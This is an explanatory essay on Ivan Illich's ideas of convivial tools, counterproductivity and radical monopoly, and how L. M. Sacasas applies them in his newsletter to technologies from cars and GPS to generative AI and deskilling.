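# L. M. Sacasas's use of Ivan Illich's idea of conviviality in The Convivial Society

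## What Illich meant by convivial tools

Ivan Illich (1926–2002) was an Austrian-born Catholic priest and social critic who withdrew from Church service in the late 1960s and turned to studying modern institutions such as schools, hospitals and transport. The American writer L. M. Sacasas named his newsletter, *The Convivial Society*, partly after one of Illich's books. In it, he draws on Illich to ask whether a technology makes people more capable and free or more dependent.

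That book is *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), a short work that Illich called a progress report. It grew out of a seminar he held in Cuernavaca, Mexico, in the summer of 1972. Between 1971 and 1976 he also published studies of schools, transport and medicine, and Mitcham (1991), in a commentary also titled *Tools for Conviviality*, points out that Illich's 1973 book is the only general analysis among the four. Illich argues in it that the growth of an industrial institution helps people up to a certain scale and harms them beyond it, and that a society can learn to recognize the turning point and set limits. David Cayley writes in *Ivan Illich* that Illich thought the modern world had reached its last chance to restrain its technologies and institutions.

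### Tools and conviviality

Illich used the word "tool" far more broadly than ordinary English does. He meant any means that people have deliberately designed to serve an end, so a hospital is a tool just as a scalpel is. He counted drills, pots, syringes and brooms as tools, but also cars, power stations, factories, school curricula, marriage laws, and the systems that produce intangible goods such as "education" and "health". He left out only things, such as basic foods, that a given culture does not treat as open to rational planning.

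Cayley, in *Illich as Revolutionary*, gives a reason for the choice of word. "Technology" sounds like a single overwhelming force, whereas people can consider tools one at a time and can imagine retooling. (Illich lost some of this confidence later, when he began to write about technical systems that their users live inside of and cannot put down.)

"Conviviality" was a riskier choice because English speakers associated it with tipsy good cheer. Illich knew this and kept the word against the advice of friends. He defined it as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence" and opposed it to industrial productivity. Although he also wrote a great deal about autonomy, he did not expect people to be self-sufficient. They need remedies, vehicles and ways to communicate, he wrote, and they cannot make all of these for themselves. He objected that industrial societies replace dependence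 on other people with dependence on machines and agencies. He wanted people to "relearn to depend on each other rather than on energy slaves", his term for machines that do people's work for them. Cayley likewise notes that "autonomous" can sound misleadingly individualistic, since whole communities can also lose the ability to act for their own purposes.

Illich uses prison as his example of life without conviviality. Prisoners in rich countries often have more goods and services than their relatives outside, but they have no say in how those things are made and cannot decide what to do with them.

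From this Illich drew a set of tests for a convivial tool. Anybody can use it easily, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. One person's use does not prevent another's. It requires no certificate, and nobody has to use it. The alphabet, the printing press and public libraries at their best come close to passing every test. A compulsory school system fails most of them, since pupils have to attend and the curriculum sets the purpose.

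The tests concern how a tool works, regardless of who uses it. Illich denied that tools are neutral and that everything depends on the user's intentions or on who owns them. He argued that networks of multilane highways, strip mines and compulsory schools do damage whether they belong to shareholders, the state or a workers' commune. He did allow that people can misuse a convivial tool. For example, he called laws that reserve dentists' drills for license holders an abuse that leaves the nature of the drill unchanged. This is a weakness in the theory, because Illich gives little help in telling when a rule is an abuse of a tool, such as a rule about who may use a drill, and when it is part of what the tool is, such as a rule about who must attend school.

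### The two watersheds

Illich's account of how a useful tool turns harmful begins with medicine. He wrote that around 1913, a patient with a standard disease first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. He called this the first watershed. The gains that followed were large and easy to verify. Germ-free water reduced infant deaths from diarrhea, quinine controlled malaria, and aspirin eased rheumatic pain. Many of the most valuable aids, such as soap, toothbrushes, condoms and a balanced diet, were cheap and required no doctor.

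The medical profession kept growing while its returns shrank. Doctors demanded longer training even as their instruments became simpler, and they judged progress by their own landmarks. New specialties rescued a few people with rare diseases at rising cost. According to Illich, medicine had passed its second watershed by the mid-1950s and was producing "iatrogenic", or doctor-induced, harm, including drug-resistant microbes, genetic damage from prenatal X-rays, and long months of dying attached to machines. Illich thought the social injury was at least as serious. As professionals took over birth, illness and death, they pushed out the mothers, aunts and friends who used to do the nursing. Demand for medical services then rose faster than hospitals could meet it, and it became, he wrote, "almost impossible for people to care".

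He saw the same pattern in schools, transport, social work and the mails. First, new knowledge solves a clearly stated problem, and people can check the result. An institution then forms around the solution, and its professionals redefine the goal as what the institution delivers, so that health comes to mean treatment and learning, years of schooling. After that, every failure looks like a shortage, and the proposed cure is more tests, teachers or research.

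The evidence for the first watershed is much better than the evidence for the second, because anyone can count the patients whom quinine cured. Past the second watershed, Illich said, the total harm done by medicine can no longer be measured in conventional terms, because nobody can add up loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering. He also said that his argument did not strictly need the dates 1913 and 1955. Both moves protect the claim from refutation by making it hard to test. Life expectancy in rich countries kept rising after 1955, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that professional medicine had become a major threat to health. It does not answer his complaint that ordinary people had lost the ability and the standing to look after one another. When he expanded the medical case into a separate book, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the statistics "not very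 full" and the rhetoric vivid.

### Counterproductivity

Illich called what happens past the second watershed counterproductivity, a term he first used as a defined concept in *Medical Nemesis* (1976), which has a chapter entitled "Specific Counterproductivity". In the earlier *Tools for Conviviality*, he wrote that an enterprise that grows too large "frustrates the end for which it was originally designed", and he spoke of negative returns and rising "marginal disutility".

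There Illich calls an institution counterproductive when its use takes away from society the thing it was meant to provide. He carefully distinguishes this from two existing economic ideas. Declining marginal utility means only that each extra dollar buys less benefit than the one before. A negative externality is a cost that falls outside the price, such as the noise and fumes that a driver imposes on a neighborhood. A government could in principle add the cost of treating cancers caused by the fumes to the price of fuel. It cannot do anything similar with the hours that a whole society loses to traffic, because that loss arises within the transport sector itself, which was supposed to save time.

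Illich based his explanation on the things people do for themselves and each other without pay, such as walking, learning by watching, or nursing a relative. A society's mobility or health depends on both these activities and the goods and services it buys. Industrial products can support the unpaid activities, and he gave bicycles, printing presses and X-ray equipment as examples. Industrial products can also prevent these activities, as when heavy traffic forces cyclists off the road or a home remedy becomes available only on prescription. Industrial output may then rise while the society becomes less mobile or healthy overall. Official figures leave out this loss because they include passenger-miles and diplomas but not walks or home cures.

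### The speed of a car

Illich put numbers to the idea in *Energy and Equity* (1973), an essay on traffic that first appeared in the newspaper *Le Monde*. By his count, the "model American male" spends over 1,600 hours a year on his car. That includes sitting in it, moving or stopped, parking it, finding it again, and working to pay for the vehicle, fuel, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. He travels 7,500 miles in that time, or 4.7 miles per hour, slightly faster than the three to four that Illich allowed a person on foot. He added that people in countries without a transportation industry do about as well by walking, and spend 3 to 8 percent of their society's time on traffic instead of 28 percent. The figures are at least consistent, since 1,600 hours a year is about 4.4 hours a day, or 27 percent of sixteen waking hours.

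The speed depends heavily on which hours are counted. Illich left out time spent in hospitals, traffic courts and garages, and time spent watching car commercials. Adding 200 hours for these would lower the speed to 4.2 miles per hour. Leaving out the hours of paid work would raise it by much more. Illich did not say how the 1,600 hours divide between using the car and paying for it, but if 400 go to driving and parking and 1,200 to earning the money, the car averages almost 19 miles per hour on the first part alone. The driver's wage also matters. With the same 400 hours of driving and parking, someone who earns twice as much needs only 600 hours of work and travels at 7.5 miles per hour, while someone who earns half as much needs 2,400 and travels at 2.7, which is slower than walking.

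The dispute is about whether to count the hours people work to pay for their cars. A skeptic can say that the driver would have held a job anyway and chose to spend some of the wages on a car. Illich counts those hours because he thinks people are compelled to work them, spending part of each day working "to earn the money without which they could not even get to work". That is a fair description where people can't reach a job without a car, and there the cost of the car is part of the cost of the trip, but his argument is much weaker where a good bus line runs close to home.

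An essay on the website Resilience explains that one can also do the calculation for a whole society, by dividing the total distance travelled by all the time that goes into building, financing and repairing cars and roads. That version would avoid the problem of a "model" driver, though it needs better data than Illich had. He cited no source for his 1,600 hours or his 7,500 miles, and he conceded that little research existed on how vehicles affect people's time. His calculation shows convincingly that a speedometer leaves out much of the time that driving takes, but it doesn't establish that the average American would have got around as fast on foot.

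### Radical monopoly

Illich uses the idea of radical monopoly to explain why people keep using cars that take so much of their time. An ordinary monopoly exists when one company controls the supply of a product. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water or beer. The monopoly would become radical only if thirst turned into a need for Coke, with no real alternative. In a radical monopoly, then, a type of product, whatever the brand, dominates a need that people could once meet in other ways.

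Cars had reached this position in Los Angeles, he argued, where they practically ruled out getting around on foot or by bicycle. Whether the traffic consists of Fords or Chevrolets makes no difference to the pedestrian. The change happens gradually. Highways cut between neighbors and push fields beyond the distance a farmer can walk. Ambulances allow clinics to move farther away than a parent can carry a sick child, and doctors stop visiting homes because cars have made the hospital the right place to be ill. By then even people who can walk as well as before, and would prefer to, need a vehicle because everything is too far away. In *The Right to Useful Unemployment and Its Professional Enemies*, Illich later described this as a form of poverty in which "the use-value of my feet is lost".

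The usual remedies for monopoly do not work against this kind. Competition among car makers does nothing for people who walk. Safer cars make the public more confident in driving and so more dependent on it. Illich imagined a utopia of free, rapid public transport, paid for by progressive taxes and open to all on equal terms, and concluded that its passengers would be "equally captive consumers of transport". The monopoly does not require a conspiracy or a law, either. Illich observed that many more people are against cars than are against driving them, because each driver considers the harm from one more car insignificant.

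His account of burial in Mexico shows the same thing happening to a skill. A generation earlier, families had managed everything about a death except opening the grave and blessing the body. Funeral homes at first struggled to find customers, because people still knew how to bury their dead. Then the homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold package deals, and legislators began to make funeral homes' services compulsory. Illich warned that radical monopoly "is generally discovered only when it is too late".

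Cayley writes that tools become radical monopolies when they cross the second watershed. Illich's own scheme is a little looser, with radical monopoly as one of six dangers that follow. The others are damage to the environment, the replacement of independent learning by programmed teaching, the concentration of power, forced obsolescence, and the frustration of people who serve their tools. A technology could therefore be clean and fairly distributed and still fail his test, a point he made about electricity.

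### Limits on industry

Illich admired bicycles, but he held that the distinction between convivial and manipulative tools is "independent of the level of technology of the tool". His example was the telephone. Anybody with a coin could call the person of their choice and conduct business, declare love or pick a quarrel, and no bureaucrat could decide what they said. The telephone network relied on advanced engineering and central administration, the mails required little technology but much scheduling, and a Mexican market ran with hardly any planning. Illich judged all three convivial on the same grounds. He expected the tools of a convivial society to be "incomparably more efficient than primitive" ones, and Mitcham concludes that he was neither a preindustrial romantic nor a purist.

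Illich wanted an end to industry's monopoly "but not the abolition of all industrial production". Trains would still run on tracks and keep to a schedule, and most households would probably not generate their own electricity during the transition. Fast intercity transport and television could stay, as long as society was not organized so that everyone had to use them. He was concerned with the balance between tools that create the demands they satisfy and tools that help people pursue their own goals.

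Illich thought politics should strike that balance. In *Energy and Equity* he set out three steps. People first have to accept that some limit is necessary. Research then identifies the range where the critical point lies. Finally, each community decides how much inequality and hurry it will put up with in exchange for powerful machines. Experts can contribute to the research, but they have no special authority over the decision, because no measurement can show what people will tolerate. Illich thought citizens could use existing legislatures and courts for this, since most constitutions do not forbid a legal ceiling on productivity, efficiency or professional monopoly.

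The limits Illich had in mind were severe. He placed the threshold for transport at around 15 miles per hour, and he admitted that it was "mere fantasy" to assume that enough people would agree to cap speeds at the level of a bicycle. He would also have excluded compulsory, open-ended schooling altogether. He did not want to abolish industry in general, but his speed limit would have come close to banning the private car as Americans used it in 1973.

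Illich left no comparable figure for computers. In *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, the computer scientists Quinton and Stefani take the telephone as evidence that a complex technology can be convivial, but they consider it an open question at what point digital technologies stop being convivial.

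## Why the newsletter bears Illich's name, and how Sacasas used him before chatbots

Sacasas was writing about *Tools for Conviviality* more than six years before he named a newsletter after it. In late 2009, as he began a doctoral program at the University of Central Florida, he started a blog called The Frailest Thing, after a line by Pascal about human life. He had a job as well as coursework and little chance to get to know other students, so he used the blog to work through his ideas. In *Conviviality and Friendship* (2011), he quoted four paragraphs by Illich on scale and limits alongside an essay by Wendell Berry, the Kentucky farmer and writer, who had argued that people can choose to restrain themselves out of neighborliness, thrift and love. Sacasas thought Illich had given the same ideas a more theoretical form.

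Sacasas announced the newsletter on 3 February 2018, in *Coming Soon* (2018), and planned to send the first issue the following week. He was also giving up the blog's Facebook page and cutting back on Twitter, where he had noticed that knowing about a technology's bad effects tempted him to think he was immune to them. In *Fraying Into the Future* (2018), his review of that year, he said he had kept up the newsletter at a "mostly monthly clip". He ran the blog alongside the newsletter until Thanksgiving Day 2019, when he closed the blog with a letter to readers signed Michael (2019). The issue numbers on Substack can mislead readers about the newsletter's age, because Vol. 1, No. 5 dates from the first weeks of the pandemic in 2020, when the newsletter was already two years old.

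Sacasas defended his choice of a newsletter in Illich's terms. In the announcement, he called it a "simple, non-coercive tool" that arrives until the reader no longer wants it. In December 2020 he told Madhu Suri Prakash and Dana Stuchul, who edit a journal of Illich studies, that email also freed him from having to keep repeating himself, as writers do on social media to reach people before a post disappears. Readers could open an issue late, reread it or delete it. This fits Illich's tests for a convivial tool well, since nobody has to subscribe and one person's reading doesn't limit another's.

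### Illich and Ellul in the title

The title honors two books. The less obvious one is *The Technological Society* by Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and Protestant theologian. Ellul wrote about what he called technique, meaning machines and every other method people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether in factories, offices, schools or propaganda. He argued that technique had once freed people but had come to rule them, so that a civilization with abundant means lost sight of what they were for.

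In *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, an interview in the newsletter Connective Tissue, Sacasas told his interviewer, Sam, that the convivial society is "something opposed to the technological society". He credited Ellul with a strident critique of how modern society is ordered and said Illich was indebted to him. Ellul also admired Illich. *Postscript* (2022), a commentary on Illich's book, quotes Ellul's remark that Illich saw the connection between technologies "perfectly" when he linked teaching and organized health care to technological growth. Illich traveled to Bordeaux in November 1993 to pay homage to Ellul.

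In 2018 Sacasas credited Ellul with the thorough critique and Illich, though also deeply critical, with a way to imagine tools that served more humane ends. Their ideas are harder to combine than the newsletter's title suggests. In 1973 Illich thought citizens could still limit their tools through legislatures and courts, whereas Ellul doubted that people already shaped by technique could distance themselves from it enough to change its direction.

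Sacasas takes from the word "convivial" a standard of scale, a kind of freedom and a practice. A convivial society runs at speeds, sizes and levels of power that suit creatures with bodies and limits. Its members use tools for their own ends and do not depend on institutions that have grown past the point of helping them. They also practice hospitality, by which he means welcoming someone, sharing a meal and sitting across a table. He told Zachary Davis, an editor of the magazine Wayfare, that Illich used to light a candle when friends gathered, as a sign that a stranger might still arrive.

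Hospitality comes mostly from Illich's later work. In 1973 Illich explained that by "conviviality" he did not mean good company around a table, but twenty years later such company had become central to his thought. Sacasas reads the early book in light of this later thought, which changes its emphasis. Illich had defined conviviality as freedom "realized in" interdependence. In Sacasas's paraphrase, people ideally achieve independence "for the sake of" interdependence, so they acquire skills partly to be of use to others.

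### The myth of limitlessness

In one issue of the newsletter, Sacasas used Illich to criticize what he called the myth of limitlessness, in a passage Carrigan quotes in his blog post *Ivan Illich on the myth of limits*. By "myth" Sacasas meant a belief that has cultural power and also contains some untruth. According to this myth, all limits are obstacles, and happiness and progress come from overcoming them. Talk of respecting a limit becomes taboo, especially when respecting it would slow growth.

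Sacasas then listed the difficulties with his own position: who decides which limits are appropriate and on what authority, how anyone would enforce them, and how a society would avoid blocking real improvements. He repeated Illich's answer that a political process should decide, not experts, but added that the present political culture hardly seemed capable of this. His account is more candid than much writing in praise of limits, but it leaves these questions unresolved.

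The idea of a threshold does help Sacasas answer a different objection. People often tell critics of a new device that every earlier device drew the same complaints, so the critics must oppose technology itself. Someone who accepts Illich's two watersheds can reply that the earlier steps were good but that a further step in the same direction may do harm. Sacasas told Prakash and Stuchul that he found this simple point valuable and generally lacking. He applied it to Facebook, whose problem he thought was obviously its scale, and said that "the only thing Facebook can ever offer you is more Facebook". But he didn't say what size would have been acceptable, whereas Illich had named a threshold of about 15 miles per hour for transport, which people could at least dispute.

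Sacasas considered some digital tools convivial, so his complaint was not about computers in general. In *Every End a Beginning*, written as the pandemic reached the United States, he pointed to a simple website that helped neighbors share childcare, and to small online groups that arranged help for the elderly. He called these precisely what Illich meant by convivial tools, because they served the people who set them up, met needs those people already had, and strengthened ties between them. Such a site runs on a global network of cables and data centers, but Illich's own example, the telephone call, also depended on a large central system.

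Sacasas's example of a community that sets limits is the Amish, who decide together whether to admit a new tool. He compares a community to an ecosystem, where a new species can change everything else. He told Sam that the Amish can set limits because they live in small groups with shared aims and some authority over their members, and he admitted that most people have none of these things.

### Care as a skill

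In *The Skill of Hospitality*, an essay for the online magazine Breaking Ground, Sacasas next considers where people might begin if politics cannot yet set limits. He starts from a March 1996 radio conversation between Illich, the philosopher Carl Mitcham and Jerry Brown, who had been governor of California and would be again. Illich told Brown that if he had to tie hope to one word, it would be hospitality.

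"Deskilling" usually refers to workers losing the ability to do part of their job after a machine takes it over. Sacasas extends the term to the loss of "the capacity to relate to and care for one another", which he calls social deskilling. Illich had already raised this concern in his account of medicine. Sacasas names it and explains why it matters outside medicine.

Sacasas begins with Illich's claim that people have a native ability to heal, console, learn, build houses and bury their dead, and that they have handed these tasks to professionals. Individuals lose a sense of being useful, and the community loses more, because these tasks also bound people together. Someone who nurses a neighbor learns that neighbor's history and becomes part of it, and the two later share a memory. Once households buy care from preschools, nursing homes and service companies, people have fewer chances to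 form these ties, and they withdraw into private consumption. They are then less able to help one another, so they need the institutions more.

Illich drew the remedy from the parable of the Good Samaritan. In his reading, Jesus answers the question of who my neighbor is by saying that I may choose one outside my own group. Illich thought this required two people to be physically present to each other. He described the tiny figure of yourself that you see in another person's pupil, and took it as an image of receiving your self as a gift from a friend. Hospitality therefore needed a threshold to lead a guest across and a table to sit at, and he thought television and the internet had broken down the walls that make a threshold possible. Classical writers had seen friendship as the finest product of a good political order, but Illich now expected any genuine political life to start from friendships.

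Sacasas concedes that this may seem naive and is hard to scale up. More seriously, he offers no evidence that people who pay for care know their neighbors less well. The opposite is possible, since a daughter who no longer nurses a parent around the clock has more time for everybody else. Unpaid care also fell mainly on women, and Sacasas's essay does not consider how much freedom many of them gained when preschools and nursing homes took over some of it. He came closer to the problem when he discussed pandemic school closures with Prakash and Stuchul. He thought it telling that so many parents felt unable to teach their own children, but he also said that a single mother without money or time could hardly treat the closures as an opportunity. Social deskilling is a plausible account of what some families lost, but it should also include the burdens that paid care and schooling lifted from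 others.

### Beacons for pedestrians

In 2021 Sacasas turned from lost abilities to what a technology requires of people who do not use it. A US infrastructure bill that had recently passed the House of Representatives included money for research on beacons that cyclists and pedestrians would wear so that self-driving cars could detect them. In *The Human-Built World Is Not Built For Humans*, he connected the beacons with Illich's remark in *Deschooling Society* that modern man tries to build a wholly man-made environment and then finds he can do so only by "constantly remaking himself to fit it".

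The same book has a story about a Mexican village where no more than a dozen cars passed each day. A man was playing dominoes on the new paved road in front of his house, where he had probably sat since he was young, when a car sped through and killed him. The tourist who told Illich about it was deeply upset, but still said that "the man had it coming to him". Sacasas thinks the tourist was assuming that people are responsible for adapting to their machines. The villager had probably neither needed nor wanted the road, but the tourist blamed him for not adjusting to it in time. Sacasas imagines a future bystander saying the same of a cyclist who was not wearing her beacon. He also thinks of how carefully he has trained his own children to watch for cars, as if it had always been dangerous for a child to walk about.

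The bill funded research and did not require anyone to wear anything, so the dead cyclist is speculation. A beacon might also save lives on roads that are already dangerous, as a reflective vest does. The example is strongest as a question about whether carmakers should have to build vehicles that reliably detect people without beacons, or people should have to carry beacons so that vehicles can detect them. If carrying a beacon became normal, walking without one would become a form of negligence, which is how a radical monopoly closes off an alternative without banning it.

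In the same essay Sacasas quotes Ellul, who counted learning to cross at traffic lights among the ways education fits people to technique. Ellul concluded that a humanity already adapted to technique cannot redirect it "with any independence". If that is true without exception, Illich's politics of limits has no one to carry it out, and Sacasas's own criticism would be hard to explain. Sacasas does not adopt the conclusion outright. He reads both men, he says, because they make him uncomfortable about his own complicity, and he tells readers that they may not agree in the end. (The same issue mentions "Surviving the Show", his essay on the late Illich's asceticism.)

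### GPS, map and compass

Sacasas gave his clearest practical test when Sam asked what a tool for or against conviviality looks like. The test is what a person can do after years of using the tool, rather than during a single use, and his example was satellite navigation. On each trip, the device seems to add to what the driver can do, because it makes an unfamiliar city easy to cross. Over hundreds of trips, however, the driver stops learning how the streets fit together and may find it almost impossible to get around without the device. A map and compass also help people find their way, but "they require something of you", and using them builds the skill.

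This differs from the tests in *Tools for Conviviality*. GPS passes most of those tests and would probably count as convivial by them because, as with the telephone, people can use it when they want and for their own purposes. Sacasas gives more weight to Illich's hope that tools would enlarge each person's competence. He does not say which standard should take priority when a tool leaves people free but makes them less able.

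Some evidence suggests that the loss is real. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lives, then had them find their way through virtual environments without it. Those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of them, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline. Heavy users had not taken up GPS because they felt they had a poor sense of direction, which counts against the explanation that bad navigators simply use GPS more. But the follow-up group was very small, the researchers did not assign drivers to use GPS or do without it, and finding one's way through a virtual environment differs from doing so in a home town. The study supports the claim that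 navigation skills weaken with disuse, but falls well short of showing that people become helpless.

A skeptic can accept all of this and ask why it matters. Few people today can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone feels less free for it. If a phone is nearly always at hand and nearly always right, drivers who cannot read a map have lost a skill they seldom need. GPS also gives independence to people who used to get lost easily, and some now make trips they would once have avoided.

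Sacasas answers that competence brings confidence, satisfaction and a sense of purpose, and that people with skills can help each other. He borrows an example from the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who suggested asking a neighbor for a drill instead of buying one. The neighbor may come over and help, which leaves the two with a finished job and a shared memory. This answer is good for skills that tie people together, such as nursing and repairing things. It is weaker for finding one's way, although people used to depend on strangers for directions and now rarely do. Sacasas allows that GPS may seem trivial and offers it as one example of a larger pattern. The skeptic's reply works for any one skill, but it weakens as people abandon more skills and the same few companies supply the replacements.

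### The body and the world as gift

Sacasas is a Christian who works at the Christian Study Center in Gainesville, Florida. He became interested in technology as a theology student, through a book by the sociologist Craig Gay on why believers so often live as if they did not believe. Gay argued that economic and technological structures form people's habits before they reason about them. From then on, Sacasas wanted to know how tools shape the people who use them.

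Sacasas's faith gives him premises that Illich, although a priest, mostly left unstated in *Tools for Conviviality*. He told Davis that the human body and its limitations are good. He bases this on the Christian doctrines of creation, the incarnation and the resurrection of the body. In his reading, these doctrines affirm embodied life, so people should not try to escape or re-engineer it. He also holds that the world is a gift, which people should receive with gratitude before they change it. He finds the same contrast at the end of *Deschooling Society*, where Illich sets a life of planning and control against one that accepts what is given.

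Because Sacasas regards a child as a gift, he questions Illich on one point. Illich had included large families among the things people should be ready to give up. Sacasas told Prakash and Stuchul that he would want to argue with this, but added that he might be misreading the passage.

Much of his case does not depend on these beliefs. An atheist can check whether GPS weakens spatial memory or whether beacons shift a burden onto pedestrians. Sacasas also says that people's aims differ with their culture and religion, and that anyone can ask whether a tool is undermining their own aims. He relies more on these beliefs when he says that limits are good in themselves. Eyeglasses and insulin overcome limits of the body, and hardly anyone regrets them, so he needs a way to tell which limits are worth keeping. Gratitude does not provide one, because a person can be thankful for their body and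 still want to repair it. He points out to Sam that Hannah Arendt, a nonreligious political philosopher, also wrote of the world as a "gift from nowhere". Her example shows that an unbeliever can share his attitude, but someone who thinks that people should overcome aging if they can would still want a reason not to try.

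## Generative AI and the loss of human competence

Generative AI, software that produces text, images and code on request, can take over far more skills than a satellite navigator can. Sacasas applied Illich's ideas to it in *Render Unto the Machine*, an essay published in The Convivial Society between June and October 2023. He quotes a recent discussion of AI in office software, apparently business professor Ethan Mollick's *Setting time on fire and the temptation of The Button*, posted on 3 June. Christianity Today had quoted Sacasas's essay by October.

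### Machine-like work

Sacasas starts with the dull tasks that ordinary people were using AI for, such as box-checking and writing that took no thought, rather than with the fear of an AI catastrophe. He argues that these tasks were easy to automate because people already did them mechanically, following scripts imposed by their organizations that a machine could follow too. Mollick gives the example of the performance review, which is boring to write but means something when a manager puts effort into it. It means much less when AI drafts the review and the employee's AI answers it.

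Employers want such replacements because they save money. Sacasas asks why everyone else finds the idea plausible, and sometimes even attractive. He attributes this to a "deep deskilling" over the last few generations. People who have handed many of their basic abilities over to institutions can easily imagine that they are replaceable.

Sacasas draws here on Illich's idea of "disabling professions", experts whose services leave people feeling unable to manage without them. In Sacasas's reading, schools and hospitals have chiefly taught people that they are not capable of living together. People who have learned this will expect to need AI as well. And if a job no longer leaves room for judgment or responsibility, the person doing it will be glad to see it automated. Sacasas concludes that modern institutions have taught people to desire their own obsolescence.

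Sacasas also quotes Illich's view that people need "tools to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them". Someone who works with a hand drill still does the job and gets better at it. People who use a tool that works for them ask for a result and receive it, which Illich thought reduced them to consumers. A chatbot can be either kind of tool, since a student can ask it to find the weak point in an essay or to write the essay. Sacasas acknowledges in a footnote that his description does not fit everything called AI.

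Sacasas's explanation works well for call-center scripts and paperwork but less well for programming or tutoring, which AI also does even though no bureaucracy had removed the thinking from them. He gives no evidence that people who doubt their own abilities are more willing to accept AI. A simpler explanation is that they think a machine could replace them because they have watched it do their work.

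The title comes from the gospel story in which Jesus, asked about paying taxes, says to give Caesar the coin that bears Caesar's image. In the Jewish tradition, human beings bear the image of God. "Let the machine have everything that is stamped with its spirit," Sacasas writes, and people should keep the rest. He had recently spent a couple of hours dealing with a credit card company's customer service, first with an automated voice, then with several employees who behaved much like it, and finally with one who took responsibility for his problem. That last employee changed the experience, and Sacasas thinks most people can do the same for someone. But it is often hard to tell what bears the machine's stamp. One manager may treat a performance review as a form to fill in, while another uses it to tell somebody that they have done well. Sacasas's rule does not settle whether the first manager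 should hand the review over to AI or start writing it properly.

### A system already "unaligned"

AI researchers usually call a model aligned when it does what its designers or users intend, though some also require it to respect human values more generally. Sacasas instead applies the word to the system that AI serves. He writes that this system was "already 'unaligned' with human values" because it made people conform to inhuman standards of scale, speed, efficiency and profitability.

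For example, a company might install a chatbot to keep customers from reaching anyone who could give them a refund. If the chatbot follows its instructions perfectly, it is aligned in the narrow sense. Sacasas would object to what the company wanted, and a more obedient chatbot would only make that worse. But his remark doesn't help with the opposite problem, in which a hospital has excellent aims and its model doesn't act on them.

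He later developed the point using the work of Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and became a critic of his own field. Weizenbaum argued that computers had arrived just in time to save old bureaucracies that might otherwise have had to change. Sacasas told Sam that AI is a "fundamentally conservative technology" for the same reason. For example, a university with more essays than its staff can read might have to consider smaller classes or fewer essays, but if software does the grading, the university can carry on as before.

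Sacasas needs to argue for his assumption that "human values" exclude speed and low cost, since people value those too. He names no threshold for AI, just as he named none for Facebook, so it is unclear how much efficiency he would accept.

### What it is good for people to do

Sacasas asks what it is good for people to do even if a machine does it faster or more cheaply, rather than trying to find tasks that machines will never manage. In 2023 he wrote that the trend would continue unless people had at least a provisional answer. He asked Sam, "Ought we still to do it anyway, even if we do it worse?"

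Sacasas gives the example of a child who brings him a rough drawing of the family's living room. An image generator such as DALL-E could produce something far more polished, but no parent would tell her she should have used it. She enjoyed making the drawing, and if she keeps at it she will become skilled. He cites G. K. Chesterton's remark that a thing worth doing is worth doing badly.

In *Do Not Resign From Life* (2026) he takes this further with the example of the swallow-tailed kite, a bird of prey. Aircraft fly faster and farther than the kite, but nobody concludes that it should stop flying. Sacasas thinks people are mistaken to base their dignity on being the only creatures that can reason or use language, because a machine that does these things then seems to take that dignity away. He is willing to grant for the sake of argument that language models can think, but he argues that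 people should still use their abilities "not because they make us special but because they make us happy". This makes his case much stronger, because no advance in AI can refute it.

He also thinks that AI is making people unhappy, and sums up his working thesis as "the arc of AI bends toward demoralization". He quotes Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University, who had begun to hear sadness when faculty and students talked about AI. Marc Watkins, whom he also quotes, writes that watching classmates use AI is enough to make students wonder whether their skills still matter, even if they don't use it themselves. Sacasas would soon argue more broadly that AI is an environment. He calls his evidence for demoralization anecdotal, and it comes mainly from universities, where people are supposed to be learning to do things for themselves.

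The child's drawing is an easy case because nobody needs it to be good. Someone with a suspicious mole wants the most accurate diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it, and a doctor's satisfaction in reading the image unaided matters very little. Paid work raises another difficulty, because a translator who has lost her clients can still translate for pleasure but not for a living. Sacasas says that he is mostly concerned with the psychological and social side, and that people turning machines against other people is "a different problem", but it is the main problem for the translator. He also concedes that saying what makes people happy requires some account of what people are, and his own is partly religious.

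### Help that nobody asked for

If people should judge for themselves what is good for them to do, it matters who decides that they need help. Illich addressed this in 1968 in "To Hell with Good Intentions", a talk that, according to Cayley, he gave in Chicago to young American Catholics. They were students preparing to volunteer in Mexico, and he told them that they were welcome to visit or study there but should not go as volunteers. Most spoke too little Spanish to find out what the villagers thought of them. Whatever they meant to bring, he said, they would be selling the American middle-class way of life. He did not doubt their generosity, but he thought it did nothing to prevent the damage. If they had to help the poor, he said, they should choose poor people who could tell them to go to hell.

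In *To Hell With Good Intentions, Silicon Valley Edition*, an issue of his newsletter from late 2024 (Vol. 5, No. 14), Sacasas used Illich's talk to criticize the technology industry. "AI for good" is the industry's name for projects that apply AI to problems such as disease and poor schooling. By Illich's reasoning, the people who run such a project can be sincere and still do harm, because they have decided what others lack and offer their own product as the remedy. For example, villagers given an AI tutor may come to see learning as something a company supplies.

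The comparison has limits. The Mexican villagers had not invited the students, whereas many people seek out chatbots and pay for them. A drug that researchers find with AI cures a patient whatever its maker's motives, and Illich praised quinine. His complaint fits best where help displaces something people were doing for themselves and is hard to refuse. Sacasas gives a good example from a parent who wrote in The New Yorker about a daughter in sixth grade. Whenever the girl starts an essay on her school laptop, an offer to help her write appears, and when she dismisses it, others follow. Mollick had met the same "Help me write" button in Google Docs in 2023, but as an adult he could choose whether to use it.

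### AI help and later skill

Sacasas argues from history, reading and anecdote rather than from the experiments on AI and skill. Those experiments are relevant to one of his claims, that people who rely on AI become less able to do without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with a total of 1,222 people. The second provides the best evidence on arithmetic. In it, 585 American adults worked through fraction problems, about half of them with a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and set three more problems. The chatbot group solved 71 percent of these, and the group that had worked alone solved 77 percent. The gap in the first trial was wider, 57 percent against 74, but its exclusion rules may have left more weak participants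 in the AI group.

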